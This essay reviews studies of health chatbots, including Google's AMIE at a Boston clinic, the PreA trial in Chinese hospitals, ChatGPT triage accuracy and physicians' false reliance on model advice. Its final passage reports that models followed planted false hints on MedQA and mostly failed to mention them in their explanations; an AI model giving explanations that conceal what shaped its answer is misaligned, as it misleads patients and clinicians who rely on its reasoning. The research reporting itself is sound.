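Many people who ask chatbots about their health are deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua and colleagues) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41%, or about 13% of all US adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned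 the person's own symptoms or condition. Questions about personal symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night.

The participants in the study by Bean and colleagues were acting, and they used chatbots from 2024. Researchers have since tried chatbots, including some built to take a medical history, with real patients. But the two main studies of this kind recruited people who were already going to see a doctor, so neither tested the decision many chatbot users face at home about whether to see one.

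### A hundred patients at a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that earlier studies had tested with actors playing patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms and history, then presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the visit. The clinician they were due to see received the transcript and a summary.

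The patients were a selected group. Each had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency. They also had to speak English as their primary language and own a computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone. The researchers excluded people with mental health complaints and, because of the hospital's ethics rules, pregnant women, so the woman with the bladder infection could not have taken part.

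Of the 114 people who started a session, 100 finished. Twelve others did not, because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedure. The remaining two left because the conversation turned to a pregnancy or a mental health problem. Both wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in the clinic's records.

A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the conversation badly distressed the patient, AMIE's replies could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations met these criteria. Supervisors spoke up three times: once to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

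Although no conversations were stopped, the true rate of stops may be above zero. If each conversation had a 3% chance of needing one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 conversations (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the study can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%, even among patients as carefully selected as these. A person at home would also have no physician to explain when to go to the emergency department.

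### How often AMIE was right

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them compared it with AMIE's list, counting a very close match as correct. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's first suggestion was right for 55 (56%). The right diagnosis was among the first three suggestions for 73 (reported as 75%) and somewhere in the list of up to seven for 88 (90%).

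An older version of AMIE had done better with actors playing patients. It put the right diagnosis first in 78% of consultations and among its first three in 90%, according to a summary of trials published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine. The Boston study used a newer model, so its lower figures probably have more to do with the patients than with the model. An actor's case is written around one definite disease, while a real complaint may clear up before anyone establishes its cause. The two studies may also have used different standards for deciding whether a diagnosis matched.

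The Boston figures could also be too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was often scored against the clinician's judgment. Most of the clinicians who returned surveys had read AMIE's suggestions before the visit. If those suggestions influenced a clinician's diagnosis, AMIE was scored partly against its own output. Its accuracy was somewhat higher for the unconfirmed diagnoses than for the confirmed ones, which would fit such an influence. But the difference was not statistically significant, and it could also arise if the unconfirmed cases were easier.

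Brodeur and colleagues also asked physicians to rate AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against the clinicians', without telling them which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had more information, because they could examine the patient, consult the medical records and read AMIE's transcript. The ratings were only partly blind. The raters offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

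AMIE's confidence rose over the course of a conversation whether or not its final list contained the correct diagnosis. When the list did contain it, AMIE had usually been more accurate from the first exchange, and further questions did not correct the other conversations. Srirag and colleagues had found something similar in triage conversations, where models made little use of information that came after the opening complaint.

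### What a study without a control group can show

Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after they talked with AMIE and remained more positive after they had seen the clinician. In interviews, many praised its detailed questions and plain language. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Physicians who rated the conversations tended to give higher marks than the patients did.

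The clinicians were fairly positive too. They returned 60 surveys, and in 44 of these they had been able to read the transcript or summary in time. They found it helpful in three-quarters of those 44 cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did at the visit.

A study like this can show that patients will use such a system, that a clinic can fit it into its work, and that serious problems are uncommon under close supervision. But every patient used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether it led to better diagnoses or faster recovery. The clinicians said patients arrived better prepared, but spending the same time writing down their symptoms might have prepared them just as well. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, suggest testing this by giving some patients a short form for listing their concerns.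 Patients and clinicians may also have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. Google's parent company paid for the research.

The study also provides little evidence about training on exams. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no additional medical training, and later on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's general training may have included exam questions, but the study did not vary that training. AMIE's developers used prompts to take it through five phases: opening the conversation, taking the history, checking its ideas against the patient's answers, presenting the possible diagnoses and closing. Between replies, it updated a summary of the patient and a list of missing information.

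Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, accept that this was a responsible design for a first study, but argue that it left out the patients who matter most for safety. They make the same criticism of the field as a whole. In one study they cite, an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases where its confidence passed a threshold, but in 87.0% of the others. They also cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical language models published up to late 2025, of which only 19 were randomized trials that followed real patients or used other real-world data.

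### A randomized trial in two Chinese hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go directly to a specialist without a referral. Some patients used PreA on their own before seeing the specialist, others used it with a helper, and a control group did not use it. PreA asked patients about their history and wrote a report for the specialist, with suggested diagnoses and tests. The analysis covers 2,069 people, about a fifth of them relatives or others accompanying a patient.

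| Outcome | PreA without a helper | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Physician's attentiveness, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Value of the report for coordinating care, rated by physicians (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Patients who had a helper did no better than those who used PreA alone, so ordinary patients could use it without help. A third of the participants had a college education, and 15% had at most finished primary school.

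Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, so the total time they spent describing their problem rose from 4.4 minutes to about 6.7. In the control group, the physician's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so its low rating is unsurprising. Patients also knew whether they had used PreA, which may have affected their ratings.

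The trial found no sign that PreA changed medical decisions. A program trained to detect from physicians' notes whether they had received PreA's reports did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot, but it also means that the notes give no evidence of better diagnoses or treatment. The main outcomes were consultation length, communication and coordination, not whether patients chose the right care or got well.

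PreA's positive results are therefore on different outcomes from those Bean and colleagues measured. PreA also used an older, small OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini, so a newer model cannot explain its success. A more important difference is that PreA asked the questions and a specialist then read its report, so patients did not have to pick the right condition from a list or decide how urgently to seek help.

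Real conversations are not necessarily better training material than exam questions. Before the trial, Tao and colleagues tested whether they could improve PreA by training a copy on transcripts from 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres. They compared the copy with the original on 300 simulated patients, and experts rated the copy lower for history-taking (3.86 against 4.56 out of 5) and diagnosis (2.47 against 4.67). The copy reproduced habits of hurried consultations, such as leaving out standard questions, and in 30% of cases it failed to offer a diagnosis when one was needed.

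This experiment compared one model before and after additional training, but it trained the model by imitation and used simulated patients. None of the studies with real patients or lay participants compared a model before and after training that rewarded correct multiple-choice answers, so any effect of such training on patients has to be inferred from benchmarks.

Tao and colleagues cite a concurrent randomized trial that they say demonstrated the efficacy of a history-taking chatbot for home use in low-resource communities. That setting is closer to how most people use ChatGPT. Sorin and Klang describe two smaller pilots. In one, which was not randomized, a chatbot at a spine clinic recorded more complete histories. In the other, 31 patients or caregivers in a children's emergency department gave their histories to ChatGPT. Physicians liked the summaries but found some details of earlier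 visits missing. Sorin and Klang argue that shorter visits and fuller histories do not show that clinicians understand the patient's main concern any better. They propose counting how often that concern is missing or wrong in the chatbot's summary.

### Newer models and the choice of care

None of these studies repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment with a current model. Testing a model without users can at least show how much someone would gain by always following its advice.

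*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The possible gain from using a model was therefore modest, and because the ranges overlap, a person who did well alone could lose accuracy by following a weak model. Symptom-checking apps varied far more, from 11.5% to 90.0%.

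*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each, asking them to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Newer models were not more accurate overall, although reasoning models such as o4-mini were better at recognising when people could stay at home. Taking the least urgent of a model's repeated answers raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, which suggests that the models often recommended more urgent care than people needed. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o1-mini and o4-mini, so these results may not hold for current ones. Making a model choose from fixed options can also understate its ability, as the dispute over ChatGPT Health showed.

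Users would still have to judge better advice for themselves. In interviews that accompanied a randomized trial, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found that people used apps and language models to gather and analyse information, but combined it and made the final decision themselves. Bean's participants lost many of the chatbots' correct suggestions at this same stage.

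Missing information also remains a problem. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers cut the patient history from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases the models classed as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

Large records of real use cannot easily replace the missing trials. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker, from 28 weeks of 2025. Users could choose a questionnaire or a conversation with a language model, and were asked afterwards what care they meant to seek. Because users chose the format, a difference between the groups might reflect who prefers conversation rather than the effect of the conversation.

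### When the user is a doctor

Physicians might benefit more than laypeople from a model's help because they know the vocabulary and can judge a suggestion. Results were mixed in the trials summarised with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. In each trial, physicians worked through written cases with or without a model, and the researchers also tested the model alone. The last column shows the share of the gap between unaided physicians and the model that physicians closed when they used it.

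| Task and model | Physicians | Unaided | With the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management reasoning, GPT-4 (2025) | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Listing possible diagnoses, a medical version of Google's PaLM 2 (2025) | 20 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

In the first trial, physicians gained almost nothing from a model that scored 18 points higher than they did alone. In the second, they nearly matched the model. The trials differed in their cases, scoring and participants, so the reason for the different results is uncertain. The first two also used only six and five cases, respectively. Still, the first result shows that people with medical training can fail to use a model's knowledge. Bean's lay participants did even worse at naming conditions, scoring below the control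 group.

Medical students gained much more in another trial. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to solve cases with or without a language model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The difference was largest for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. With a model, 85.3% of students identified it, and without one, none did. A model seems to help most when users have the facts of the case but would not have thought of the diagnosis themselves.

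People who follow a model's good advice may also follow its bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each received a model's answers to 16 questions, without being warned that some of the answers and supporting citations were wrong. The model's answers improved the physicians' accuracy but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong.

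A study in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya found the same risk when a language model advised clinicians during visits. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation, most often about medication. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting injury to patients. The adoption rate is evidence against relying on clinicians to catch every error, but these percentages alone do not show whether patients would have been safer without the model, since clinicians also make mistakes unaided.

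### Lay and physician ratings of the same answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions posted on AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The laypeople rated all three models' answers favourably, while the physicians' ratings differed between models.

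With so few raters, the result is weak evidence about the public or physicians in general. The two groups also rated different qualities. Laypeople rated how easy an answer was to understand and act on, and how trustworthy it seemed, while physicians rated its accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential for harm. An answer can be clear but incomplete, so both groups could be right. Only Claude was limited to 300 tokens per answer, which may have lowered its completeness ratings. Still, the laypeople's ratings would have been a poor way to choose the medically safest model.

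Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' explanations revealed what had influenced their answers. They gave the models 100 MedQA questions with a false hint, such as a statement that option B was correct. The models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. Similarly, if a patient suggests a cause such as stress, a model might give a persuasive medical explanation for it without mentioning that the suggestion had influenced its answer.
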